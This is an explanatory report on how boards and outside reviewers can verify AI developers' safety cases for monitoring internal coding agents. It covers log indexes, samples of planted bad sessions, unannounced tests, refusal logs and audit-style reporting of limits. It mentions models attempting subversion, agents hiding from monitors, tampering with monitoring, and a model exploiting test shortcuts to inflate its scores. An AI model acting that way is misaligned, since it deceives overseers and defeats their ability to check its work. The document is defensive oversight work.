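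*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others, used with the jackknife formula. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the total number of flaws found and adds a share of those that only one team found, which is half when there are two teams. In the first example, ten flaws are on only one list, so the estimate is 16 + 5 = 21. In the example with 40 flaws, the formula gives about 33, which is closer than 29 but still too low.

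The same study tried to correct the estimates using the size of the errors in earlier inspections. It identified theoretical limitations of this method, and its data confirmed them. A company therefore can't assume that adding, say, 30% to every estimate will fix the problem.

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argue in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* for reporting a range instead of a single number. For lists of 12 and 10 flaws with six in common, a standard approximation gives a range of about 16 to 25 flaws in total. This range still assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find.

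Two teams can provide more than two lists of findings with little extra work. If each team has three members who write down their findings before they talk to one another, the reviewer has six lists to compare. The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case also began by recording their findings separately, although they did it to avoid influencing one another. Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same flaw. If two people word one flaw so differently that nobody notices the match, the overlap in the example drops from six to five and the estimate rises from 20 to 24.

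Teams with different specialisms will find fewer of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too high. If one team knows about permissions and the other about logging, they might have only one finding in common, and the formula would give 120 flaws. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, but such a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking.

### When to read more

If the reviewer finds a bad session, she may want to draw a larger sample. She and management should agree in advance on when she can do so. Otherwise, management can argue that she has seen enough, or she can keep reading until the figures look acceptable. Election officials have a well-developed version of such a rule, called a risk-limiting audit.

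In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the result the voting machines reported. As *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* explains, they keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the outcome. If they never get it, they count every ballot. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5% limit, there is at least a 95% chance of a full count if the reported winner actually lost.

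One common method uses a running score. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate race got 60% of the votes:

- The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random.
- For each ballot for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%).
- For each ballot for the loser, they multiply it by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%).
- They stop when the score reaches 20.

If the race was really a tie, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even smaller. The auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot without exceeding the 5% limit. If the reported 60% is correct, they need about 150 ballots on average. At 51% to 49%, they need about 15,000, because a smaller lead takes more evidence to confirm.

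A reviewer of agent logs also has to account for the added risk of error if she extends her sample after seeing the results. Suppose she plans to read 300 sessions and accept the claim that fewer than 1% are bad if she finds none. If she finds one, she will read another 173 and accept the claim if those are clean, because one bad session in 473 gives the same bound as none in 300. Each step is valid by itself. But if 1% of the sessions really are bad, she would wrongly accept the claim 4.9% of the time after the first step and another 2.6% after the second, for a total risk of 7.5%.

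To keep the risk at 5%, she can read 368 sessions first. If they are all clean, she accepts the claim. If exactly one is bad, she reads another 129, which must all be clean. If she finds two or more bad sessions at any point, she can't support the claim. Allowing for a second look adds 68 sessions to the first reading, which takes less than six hours.

Election officials can settle the question with a full count, but the reviewer can't read all 200,000 sessions. The agreement therefore has to specify an alternative, for instance that the company withdraws the claim until it has fixed the cause and the reviewer has drawn a new sample.

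Risk-limiting audits also depend on complete records. Fryklund, who drafted a guide to these audits for the Carter Center, discusses the need for paper ballots, a complete chain of custody and a ballot manifest. The manifest lists where all the ballots are and how many each container holds, so it serves the same purpose as the fixed index. Appel and Stark (2020) pair risk-limiting audits with compliance audits, which check whether the paper trail is trustworthy. If someone removed ballots before officials compiled the manifest, a flawless sample of the rest could confirm the wrong winner.

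These audits take preparation, and Democracy Fund (2020) tells election officials that the audits need time and teamwork. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2023), in *Election Auditing*, report that there are no standards for reporting the results of election audits and that very little research has examined whether audits raise public confidence. A board therefore can't assume that a sound procedure will reassure people who hear only that an audit took place.

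### Unannounced checks

A company that knows when a review will happen can prepare for it. Preparation is often harmless, but the reviewer may then see a system in better condition than usual. If she wants to know whether an engineer answers urgent alerts within 30 minutes, an unannounced check at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is more informative than one scheduled in advance for a Tuesday afternoon.

Surprise visits are not very good at finding occasional failures. If logging is off on one day in ten, a single random visit has a 10% chance of falling on such a day. The reviewer would need 29 visits for a 95% chance of catching at least one day when logging is off.

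Running test sessions at random times takes less effort. The reviewer, or a program she controls, starts an agent on a randomly chosen machine and has it do something that should trigger an urgent alert but can't cause damage. She then checks whether the session reached the logs, whether the monitor flagged it and how soon an engineer responded, so one test can provide evidence about all three claims in the monitoring case.

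The company will need to tell one or two senior people about the tests so that nobody shuts down a real service in response. If those people warn the engineers, or if the test sessions are easy to recognise, the results will be misleadingly good. The reviewer can test only the machines she knows about. Surprise is most useful for things people can change quickly, such as settings and staffing, and adds little when she examines records of a training run that ended months ago.

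### A log of refused requests

A company's refusal to show something is often easier to interpret alongside the company's other refusals. For each request, the reviewer can log the date, the claim it relates to, the company's answer and reason, who decided, and any substitute offered.

Suppose an auditor made 40 requests and the company refused only four. If all four concerned the completeness of the logs, she has little basis for judging the safety case's first claim. A record of requests and refusals takes almost no effort to keep, and it lets a director ask whoever refused a request to explain why.

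Companies can delay instead of refusing, so the company and the reviewer should agree that an unanswered request counts as a refusal after, say, ten working days. A reviewer who expects a refusal may also not bother to ask. If she discusses requests informally first and withdraws the ones that would cause trouble, the log will look much better than it should, so she should write down every request before discussing it.

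### Confidential channels for staff

Employees can tell a reviewer about problems she wouldn't know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". In the monitoring case, the weekend machine is missing from the inventory, but the researcher who set it up and the people who sit next to him know that it exists.

Few employees may respond to an open invitation to be interviewed. When METR relied on volunteers in its 2025 pilot review, it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. The reviewer could instead choose a dozen engineers at random and ask them all the same questions in private, including which systems they would worry about. An employee with a concern then doesn't stand out by talking to the reviewer, who also hears from people who wouldn't have volunteered.

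The reviewer should treat what employees tell her as leads to check, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges. She can easily verify a tip about an unlogged machine by visiting it. The channel employees use to reach her also has to be confidential. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion to protect trade secrets include having company employees observe embedded reviewers as they work. If an observer sits in on interviews, few engineers will say anything that could damage their careers.

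### Apollo's claim-based principles

All these techniques work better if the reviewer knows exactly what she is testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. Apollo describes the principles, which focus on the risk of scheming, as a minimal starting point and says that many build on established auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

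Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because tests of a finished model come too late. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

The day after it published the principles, Apollo set out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely. The four areas of its pilot at OpenAI, announced six weeks later, are similar, but some of the wording is weaker:

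| Subject | Apollo's proposal in October | The pilot in November |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training did not incentivise subversion | The same |
| Tests | Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | Models never attempted subversion | Models have not attempted it |
| Reasoning | People or monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Such reasoning would be detectable |

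The left-hand version comes from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The pilot's claims appear in OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes. The difference in the last row could matter a great deal, because reasoning may be detectable in principle even if nobody has switched on the monitor. To establish the stronger claim, Apollo would also have to check that the monitor runs everywhere and that someone acts on its alerts.

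A partial review is easier to interpret if the developer writes down its claims in advance. If the developer has committed to four claims and the report covers two, readers can see which ones are missing. The developer also can't respond to a bad result by saying that it meant a narrower claim.

A single genuine attempt would disprove the claim that models never attempted subversion, but no sample of clean sessions can prove it. The reviewer therefore has to report how much she searched and how likely the search was to find an attempt if there was one. The approach also depends on who writes the claims, because a developer can word one so narrowly that it is true but useless. A list of claims also doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to include. The two-team search partly remedies this, because the teams can look for dangers that are not on the list.

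### A plan for the monitoring case

The reviewer can combine these techniques in one plan. The table also gives what is publicly known about their use by AI developers and their outside reviewers.

| Element | What happens in the monitoring case | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | The company sends a daily hash of an index of all sessions, including those it withholds | A proposal; OpenAI has recommended tamper-proof storage for transcripts |
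| Completeness test | The reviewer traces 300 agent launches from the login records to the index | Used in the Hugging Face investigation, with messages instead of launches |
| Planted sessions | Outsiders write 200 bad sessions to test the monitor and add 40 of them to the reviewer's sample | Researchers have tested alignment audits with planted flaws; no known use to measure an outside reviewer's detection rate |
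| Two teams | Two teams of three look separately for gaps in the argument | Separate reading in the DeepMind review; no known estimate of missed flaws |
| Rule for enlarging the sample | The reviewer reads 368 sessions, then 129 more if exactly one is bad | A proposal; OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more transcripts, but without a rule agreed in advance |
| Unannounced checks | The reviewer runs 30 test sessions at random times | A proposal |
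| Refusal log | The reviewer records every request and gives the log to the board | Transluce has said it will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers; Apollo can disclose refused attestations |
| Confidential channel | The reviewer interviews 12 randomly chosen engineers in private | METR could contact Anthropic's staff privately in 2025; its interviewee was a volunteer |
| Claims fixed in advance | The company commits to its three claims before the review starts | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has four agreed claims |

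The plan takes roughly 290 hours if each planted session takes half an hour to write and each member of the two teams spends 20 hours on the search. That is less than 1% of the time needed to read all 400,000 logs.

Suppose the results are good. The reviewer finds all 300 launches in the index, and the monitor misses no more than four of the 200 planted sessions. She finds 28 of the 40 planted bad sessions and no genuine ones among the 368. Her detection rate is therefore about 70%, which raises the bound on bad sessions from 1% to about 1.4%, or 2,900 of the 200,000 sessions in which an agent could change shared systems. All 30 test sessions get a response in time, so fewer than about 10% of such tests would fail. She can be about 95% confident in each of these statements, and so at least 80% confident that all four are true, provided that the planted and test sessions resemble real ones.

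If the board is worried about 20 bad sessions rather than 2,900, the sample is far too small. An AI model could read all 200,000 sessions, and the 200 planted ones would show roughly how many bad sessions it misses. Checking its false alarms might add 167 hours.

Even then, the plan covers only one quarter and assumes that the company is basically honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would withstand deception by the company. The top level would require much more than this plan. However, the hashed index and the refusal log need no new research, and a developer could introduce both next quarter.

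## How should the limits of a review be reported to the board?

Even if the reviewer follows this plan perfectly, she won't have seen everything. Suppose the company withheld its security team's 30,000 sessions. A director who reads "internal agents are adequately monitored" at the top of a four-page summary can't tell whether that sentence covers those sessions. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, because investors rely on their opinions without seeing the evidence. They now use a few standard wordings, each of which indicates a certain amount of work or a certain kind of gap.

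### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for checking a company's statements about anything other than its past accounts. It is mainly for professional accountants, but other competent reviewers can use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. It allows conclusions of two strengths.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states her opinion positively: "In our opinion, engineers looked at urgent alerts within 30 minutes." For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and writes something like "Based on our work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that engineers missed the 30-minute limit."

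An auditor who had barely looked could truthfully write the second sentence. The standard therefore requires even limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. If the auditor comes across something suspicious, she must investigate until she can decide whether it is a real problem.

In a limited assurance engagement, she can examine fewer items and rely more on questions to staff. In a reasonable assurance engagement, she has to understand the company's controls over the information and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking staff. If she intends to rely on those controls, she also has to test that they work. In the monitoring case, a limited assurance review of the third claim might involve interviewing the on-call manager and looking at the recorded response times. A reasonable assurance review would need something like the 30 unannounced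 test sessions.

Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. Under the standard, the auditor uses professional judgement to decide how much evidence is enough, so a director shouldn't read "reasonable assurance" as 95% confidence.

The conclusions of limited and reasonable assurance reports are easy to confuse, and the limited form, "nothing came to our attention", can even sound stronger. Every limited assurance report must therefore explain that the auditor did less work and that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The IAASB also forbids auditors to report orally or with a symbol unless a written report is readily available, because people can misunderstand such short forms, just as a board can misunderstand a green light on a slide.

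An auditor can give separate conclusions of different strengths on different parts of a subject. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that combines reasonable and limited assurance. This approach suits safety cases well. A reviewer may be able to give reasonable assurance about response times, but only limited assurance that the three claims cover every way a serious action could escape notice, since that depends on people having looked for gaps and found none. The safety case's conclusion depends on both the response times and the coverage, so the company shouldn't advertise the whole case as having reasonable assurance.

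Directors should also check whether the review's conclusion is about the underlying facts or the company's statement about them, since ISAE 3000 allows either. In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A board needs to hear both judgements, especially if it will rely on the same managers for the next safety case.

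### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* covers what auditors of accounts do when they can't give a clean opinion. (National regulators issue their own editions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.) The choice of opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem could spread:

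| What happened | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if the items it affects could make up a substantial share of the accounts, or if readers can't understand the accounts without the missing information. In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the problem or its possible effects. In a disclaimer, she expresses no opinion. Instead of stating that she audited the accounts, she must state that the company engaged her to audit them.

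The amount of withheld material is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the monitoring case, the 30,000 withheld sessions belong to one team, so a qualified conclusion would probably be right. But if that team's agents held most of the administrator rights in the company, the gap could be pervasive. If the company had instead shared every log but refused access to the login records and the inventory of machines, the reviewer could not tell how many sessions were missing or where, and she would have to disclaim a conclusion.

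An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on parts of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. Applying the same rule to safety case reviews would stop a company from announcing that the reviewer had "confirmed two of the three claims" when she couldn't judge the third. The board would still want to know that the monitor performed well, and the reviewer can report this as a finding without giving an opinion. ISAE 3000 lets auditors list findings as long as they keep them clearly separate from the conclusion.

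In extremely rare cases, an auditor must also disclaim an opinion when she has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't judge their combined effect. This may be more common in AI safety cases, where doubts that are tolerable separately can add up to a serious one.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still report the problems she knows about, so withholding evidence won't let a company hide an error she has already found. Under these rules, QinetiQ could not have given a clean opinion on the Nimrod safety case, which it endorsed without having read the manufacturer's reports.

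*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that, if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should assume the withheld material is unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). The paper cites ISA 705 as a precedent, but that standard allows an adverse opinion only when the auditor has enough evidence of a pervasive error. If she lacks evidence, she reports that she doesn't know. ISAE 3000 gives the proposal a little more support, because it counts a refusal to provide a requested written statement as evidence in itself.

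Directors can find out more easily than an outside reviewer how often the company refuses harmless requests. When the company refuses a request, the reviewer should therefore report the refusal and the stated reason, and let the board judge what the refusal implies, unless she has specific grounds for suspicion.

### When management imposes the limit

A gap in the evidence can be nobody's fault. Someone may have destroyed a record by accident, or the auditor may have arrived after the process she needed to observe had finished. If she can get equivalent evidence another way, it doesn't count as a limit at all. The rules are stricter when management causes the gap after the audit has begun. Under ISA 705, if the limit is likely to affect her opinion:

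1. The auditor asks management to remove it.
2. If management refuses, she informs the directors, unless all of them are also managers, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way and the possible effects are material but confined, she qualifies her opinion.
4. If the possible effects are pervasive, she resigns where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.
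5. Before resigning, she tells the directors about any errors she found that would have changed her opinion.

The second step is the most useful for a board, because directors learn of the refusal while they can still overrule management or arrange a compromise. In the monitoring case, the committee could ask the security team to let the reviewer read the team's sessions in the office, on a company laptop. If the committee first heard of the refusal in the final report, it would have to decide without the evidence or postpone the decision.

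Resignation is a serious threat when the law requires a company to have an auditor, but a much weaker one when a developer chose to invite the reviewer and can carry on without her.

Sometimes the contract limits the review from the start. Under ISAE 3000, if an auditor believes the proposed terms would force her to disclaim a conclusion, she must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. This rule is relevant to the dispute over Apollo's access at OpenAI, in which Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably be unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo isn't working under the accountants' standard, and it can publicly explain the limits of its review. It may still learn a lot about the training run. But if the prediction is right, an accountant would have called the work research or consulting, and OpenAI's board should not count it as assurance.

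The standard also doesn't let the auditor agree to new terms partway through without a reasonable justification, or disregard evidence she gathered under the old ones. Suppose she finds a bad administrator session, and management then proposes to exclude administrators from the scope. Even if the change were justified, she would have to take that session into account.

Auditors also ask the company to state in writing that it has given them all the relevant information it knows of. This statement is necessary, but it is never sufficient by itself and can't replace other evidence that should be available. Anthropic's corrected answer on METR's assurance checklist shows why.

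### What directors have to hear from an auditor

An auditor who expects to give anything other than a clean opinion must tell the directors why and show them the wording she plans to use. ISA 705 also requires her to give the reasons for missing evidence in the report. If a company refused her access to 30,000 sessions because they reveal how its defences work, for example, she would have to report the refusal and the company's reason as well as the number of sessions she did not examine.

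American rules involve directors earlier. The PCAOB's *AS 1301* requires the auditor to agree the terms of the audit with the board's audit committee and record them in an engagement letter. The auditor must also give the committee timely observations on significant matters, according to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus*. FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication “integral”*, which described the rule when it was new in 2012, lists two further subjects for the committee: any difficulty the auditor had in performing the audit, and any difficult or contentious matter on which the auditor consulted people outside the audit team. These are minimum requirements, and the rule's original text, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 16*, left auditors free to raise anything else.

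If a developer's safety committee followed the same practice, it would agree the scope directly with the reviewer. It would then know from the start which claims the review would not cover, and would hear about disputes over access from the reviewer. If the committee received everything through management, it would depend on the people under review to report when they had refused access.

### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

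*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how well a review would stand up to a company that was trying to deceive the reviewers. Each level includes the access reviewers get at the levels below it. The accountants' two strengths of assurance don't describe resistance to deception.

| Level | Time | Access | Resistance to deception | What a board may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
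| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model; some internal information about one system | Would miss any intentional concealment; takes the company's statements largely at face value | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Unredacted safety cases, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | Can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results; assumes the company isn't actively deceiving | In the areas sampled, the company's practice matches its documents |
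| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, training data, internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Catches most concealment; could miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Conclusions about the whole company are very likely to be true |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice, several independently chosen teams | Built to withstand a well-resourced company that exploits every chance to cheat | Even a party that distrusts the company could rely on the result |

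The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to the paper, AAL-2 would probably be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The paper calls its descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches, so the boundaries between them are likely to change.

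Real reviews don't match one level exactly. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has the open-ended length of AAL-3 and some of its access. But Anthropic withholds several categories of information, while AAL-3 would let the auditor examine anything and would involve more than one accredited auditor. The arrangement probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. The plan for the monitoring case is closest to AAL-2. It includes hashed logs and unannounced checks from the higher levels, but still assumes the company is basically honest.

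A level describes the depth of the work, not whether the result was good. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The names can also mislead. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", but the paper acknowledges that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. A director who hears "limited assurance" should ask whether the reviewer means AAL-1 or the accountants' term.

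At any level, an audit can be right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal tool with wider permissions carries more risk.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a monitoring threshold after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
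- Each part is safe separately, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The public product is well protected, but the systems that store the model's weights are not.

For this reason, the paper recommends that auditors list the assumptions that must hold for what they examined to represent the whole company, and that conclusions lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. In the monitoring case, a clean report on coding agents would depend on the assumption that the company runs no other kind of agent with similar access.

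### What AI evaluators put in their reports

Guidance from the AI industry focuses on how evaluators test models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report cover the claim under test, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for anything that could distort the result.

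OpenAI gives examples of how much these details can matter. In one evaluation, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about six hours. In a cyberattack test by Britain's AI Security Institute, letting a model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit tested. A board that saw only the result for the lower limit would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could do.

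The guidance is much less helpful about missing evidence. Evaluators should give the six items "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but the list doesn't include a record of what was left out for those reasons. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which Apollo and Transluce are now assessing at OpenAI.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is more general. It asks for clear documentation, comprehensive results and openness about limitations, but does not list the items to report and leaves standard reporting to future work. Its most useful point for a board is that outside work can serve three purposes. Assessors may check the developer's own assessment, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Work of the last kind, such as Goodfire's at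 OpenAI, mostly does not check any claim. The paper also warns that a document review shows how a safeguard should work in theory, which may differ from how it performs under stress.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has its own list for audit reports, and it comes closest to what a board needs:

| Item | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or risk under review | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
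| Exact version and settings | Yes, in detail | No | Yes, as conditions for the conclusion |
| Time, computing or money spent | Yes, in detail | No | Not as a separate item |
| Checks for distorted results | Yes, in detail | In general terms | As part of the reasoning |
| Exclusions, including refused access, and why | No | Limitations in general | Yes |
| Strength of the conclusion | Only for measures of ability that are still rising | No | Yes |
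| When the conclusion lapses | No | No | Yes |

The differences partly reflect different purposes. OpenAI wrote about single tests, and anyone repeating a test needs to know its budget and settings. A board deciding whether to rely on a safety case needs the last three rows more. The paper also mentions AEF-1, a baseline standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. A reviewer could combine OpenAI's list with AEF-1 and omit very little.

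### What the public can't see and what the board can't see

The security and commercial reasons for keeping findings from the public rarely apply to directors, who have a duty to keep the company's secrets and oversee the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the board and relevant executives, a lightly redacted version to other employees, and a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair to the public.

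METR's criteria apply to the public version, but a redaction there need not affect the board's decision if directors can read the full report. The full report can't help them with material the reviewer never saw, such as the 30,000 sessions.

There are two cases in between. In the first, the reviewer has seen something that the board's copy omits, such as the name of an engineer who spoke to her in confidence. The board can usually accept this if she confirms that the omission doesn't affect her conclusion. In the second, the board can see something that the reviewer couldn't. Legal privilege normally belongs to the company, so directors can ordinarily read a lawyer's report on an incident that management won't show to outsiders. They should ask whether anything in it contradicts the reviewer's findings, because nobody else has read both.

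A short list of the missing material would make these cases easy to tell apart. For each item, the reviewer would record who has seen it and whether it affects her conclusion.

### A coverage statement for the monitoring case

The reviewer could put all of this on one page at the front of her report. The following invented example assumes that she carried out the plan with good results, and that in 20,000 of the 30,000 withheld sessions an agent could change systems other people rely on. That leaves 180,000 such sessions she could review.

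**Coverage statement: monitoring of internal agents, 1 October to 31 December 2026**

The reviewer's conclusion is qualified. Her tests support the three claims in the safety case, within the limits given below, except for the possible effects of the withheld sessions. She gives limited assurance that the claims cover every way a serious action could escape notice, meaning that no unresolved gap came to her attention.

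| Claim | Tested | Read but not tested | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs are complete and nobody can alter them | 300 agent launches in the login records, all found in the index; hashes of every log opened | Inventory of machines | No agent runs outside the login system; nobody alters a log before the company hashes it |
| The monitor flags at least 95% of serious unauthorised actions | 200 planted sessions, of which it flagged 196 | The company's own test, in which it flagged 192 of 200 | The planted sessions resemble real ones; agents don't hide from the monitor |
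| An engineer looks at every urgent alert within 30 minutes and can stop the agent | 30 unannounced test sessions, all answered in time | Response times for 1,500 alerts; the shutdown procedure | The shutdown procedure works on a live system |
| The three claims are sufficient | A search by two teams, which found nine gaps, seven of them on both lists; the company has closed all nine | The company's list of hazards | Neither team shares a blind spot with the company |

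- **Population and sample.** The reviewer drew 368 sessions at random from the 180,000 and found no bad ones. She noticed 28 of 40 planted sessions. She is 95% confident that fewer than about 2,600 of the 180,000 were bad.
- **Refusals.** The company refused two of 40 requests. The head of security withheld the 30,000 sessions because they reveal the company's defences. The general counsel withheld a report on an October incident because of legal privilege. Neither offered a substitute.
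- **Redactions.** The board's copy has none that affect the conclusion. The public version omits how four planted sessions escaped the monitor, so its readers can't judge whether the four had a common cause.
- **Expiry.** The board should not rely on this statement after 31 March 2027. It lapses earlier if the company replaces the model, changes the monitor or the agents' permissions, or learns of a serious action that the monitor missed. The reviewer gives no assurance about events after 31 December 2026.

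An ordinary summary would probably omit several entries in this statement. The bound of 2,600 applies only to the sessions the reviewer could open. If every withheld session were bad, the total could reach 22,600, or 11% of the 200,000. If she had drawn her sample from all 200,000, about 37 of the 368 sessions would have been withheld, and under the auditors' sampling rules she would have had to count each of them as bad. Excluding the withheld sessions from the population gives her a much better figure, which is acceptable only because the statement makes the exclusion obvious.

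The figure also depends on a detection rate she measured with only 40 planted sessions. The true rate could be as low as about 54%, which would raise the bound to about 3,400.

The safety case covers January to March, but under ISAE 3000 an auditor's conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, which here is October to December. For the next quarter, the board has only management's statement that nothing important will change. If the company replaces the model on 20 January, that statement no longer holds from that day, and somebody has to be responsible for telling the committee.

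## What can a board decide on the strength of a partial review?

A coverage statement shows directors what the reviewer examined, but they still have to judge how far a clean result should change their minds. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the safety case contains a material flaw, meaning an error or gap that would change their decision. The reviewer examines 40% of the places where such a flaw could be, has a 75% chance of noticing a flaw in those places, and reports that she found none.

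### The update from a clean report

If the case is flawed, the reviewer finds the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, so she misses it 70% of the time. If the case is sound, her report is always clean. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be flawed and 800 sound. She would give clean reports on 140 of the flawed cases and all 800 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

140 ÷ (140 + 800) ≈ 15%

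If she had covered everything at the same detection rate, she would have missed only 50 of the 200 flawed cases, and the chance would be 50 ÷ 850, or about 6%.

Most of the remaining doubt concerns the part she didn't read. Of the 140 flawed cases she passed, 120 have their flaw there. The chance of a flaw in the part she covered has fallen from 8% to about 2%, while the chance of one in the rest has edged up from 12% to nearly 13%. (It rises because the calculation allows only one flaw per case, so ruling out some hiding places makes the others slightly more likely.)

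The calculation also assumes that the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere, that the reviewer never raises a false alarm and that nobody steered her towards the clean parts. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Chance of a material flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| She notices every flaw in the part she covers | 13% |
| She notices only half of them | 17% |
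| Her 40% holds 80% of the chance of a flaw, because she chose the riskiest parts | 9% |
| Her 40% holds 10% of the chance of a flaw, because the company chose the tidiest parts | 19% |
| A flawed case has three flaws, scattered at random | 8% |
| The directors start at 50% | 41% |
| The directors start at 5% | 4% |

In this example, the starting figure matters most, followed by the choice of what to read and then how carefully she reads it. Directors have little data on which to base the starting figure, but the few outside reviews so far don't suggest that 20% is too pessimistic. METR found that the evidence in one of three Anthropic documents was inadequate to support the document's conclusion, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found many unresolved doubts. Directors who disagree about the starting figure can each do the calculation with their own figure. If they all reach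 the same decision, they don't need to settle the disagreement.

### Several reports on the same data

A company may present its board with clean reports from three reviewers. If each reviewer independently picked 40% of the material at random, the chance that all three would miss an existing flaw is 0.7³, or about 34%, and their clean reports lower the chance that a flaw exists to 8%. If all three examined the same 40%, that chance falls only to 13%. A hundred more reviewers of the same 40% could not lower it below 13%, because none of them would have looked at the other 60%.

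Shared data can also be wrong. If the company's inventory omits a machine, an internal control team, an internal auditor and an external auditor who all start from that inventory will miss it. The board committee that the White House Accord calls for would hear from all three and could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Directors should ask which records each report relied on and who produced them. A modest check against a cloud provider's bills may add more assurance than another expert opinion on the company's own logs.

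### Approve, restrict, extend or refuse

To decide, the board has to compare the harm from approving a flawed case with the benefit from approving a sound one. If the harm is nine times as large, the board should approve only when the chance of a flaw is below 10%. The clean partial review lowers the chance only from 20% to 15%, so the board should still not give full approval. If the harm were 999 times as large, the limit would be 0.1%, and no review in the table would bring the chance close to that. The board would then have to reduce the possible damage, for instance by cutting the agents' permissions.

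One option is to approve only the uses that the review covered, where the chance of a flaw is about 2%. In the monitoring case, the board could let most agents continue but suspend the security team's agents, whose sessions the company withheld. This works only if the approved uses don't depend on anything unexamined. Every agent depends on the shutdown procedure, and the invented coverage statement includes the untested assumption that this procedure works on a live system. The board could therefore make approval conditional on a live shutdown test within two weeks, and decide in advance to stop the agents if the test hasn't been done by then.

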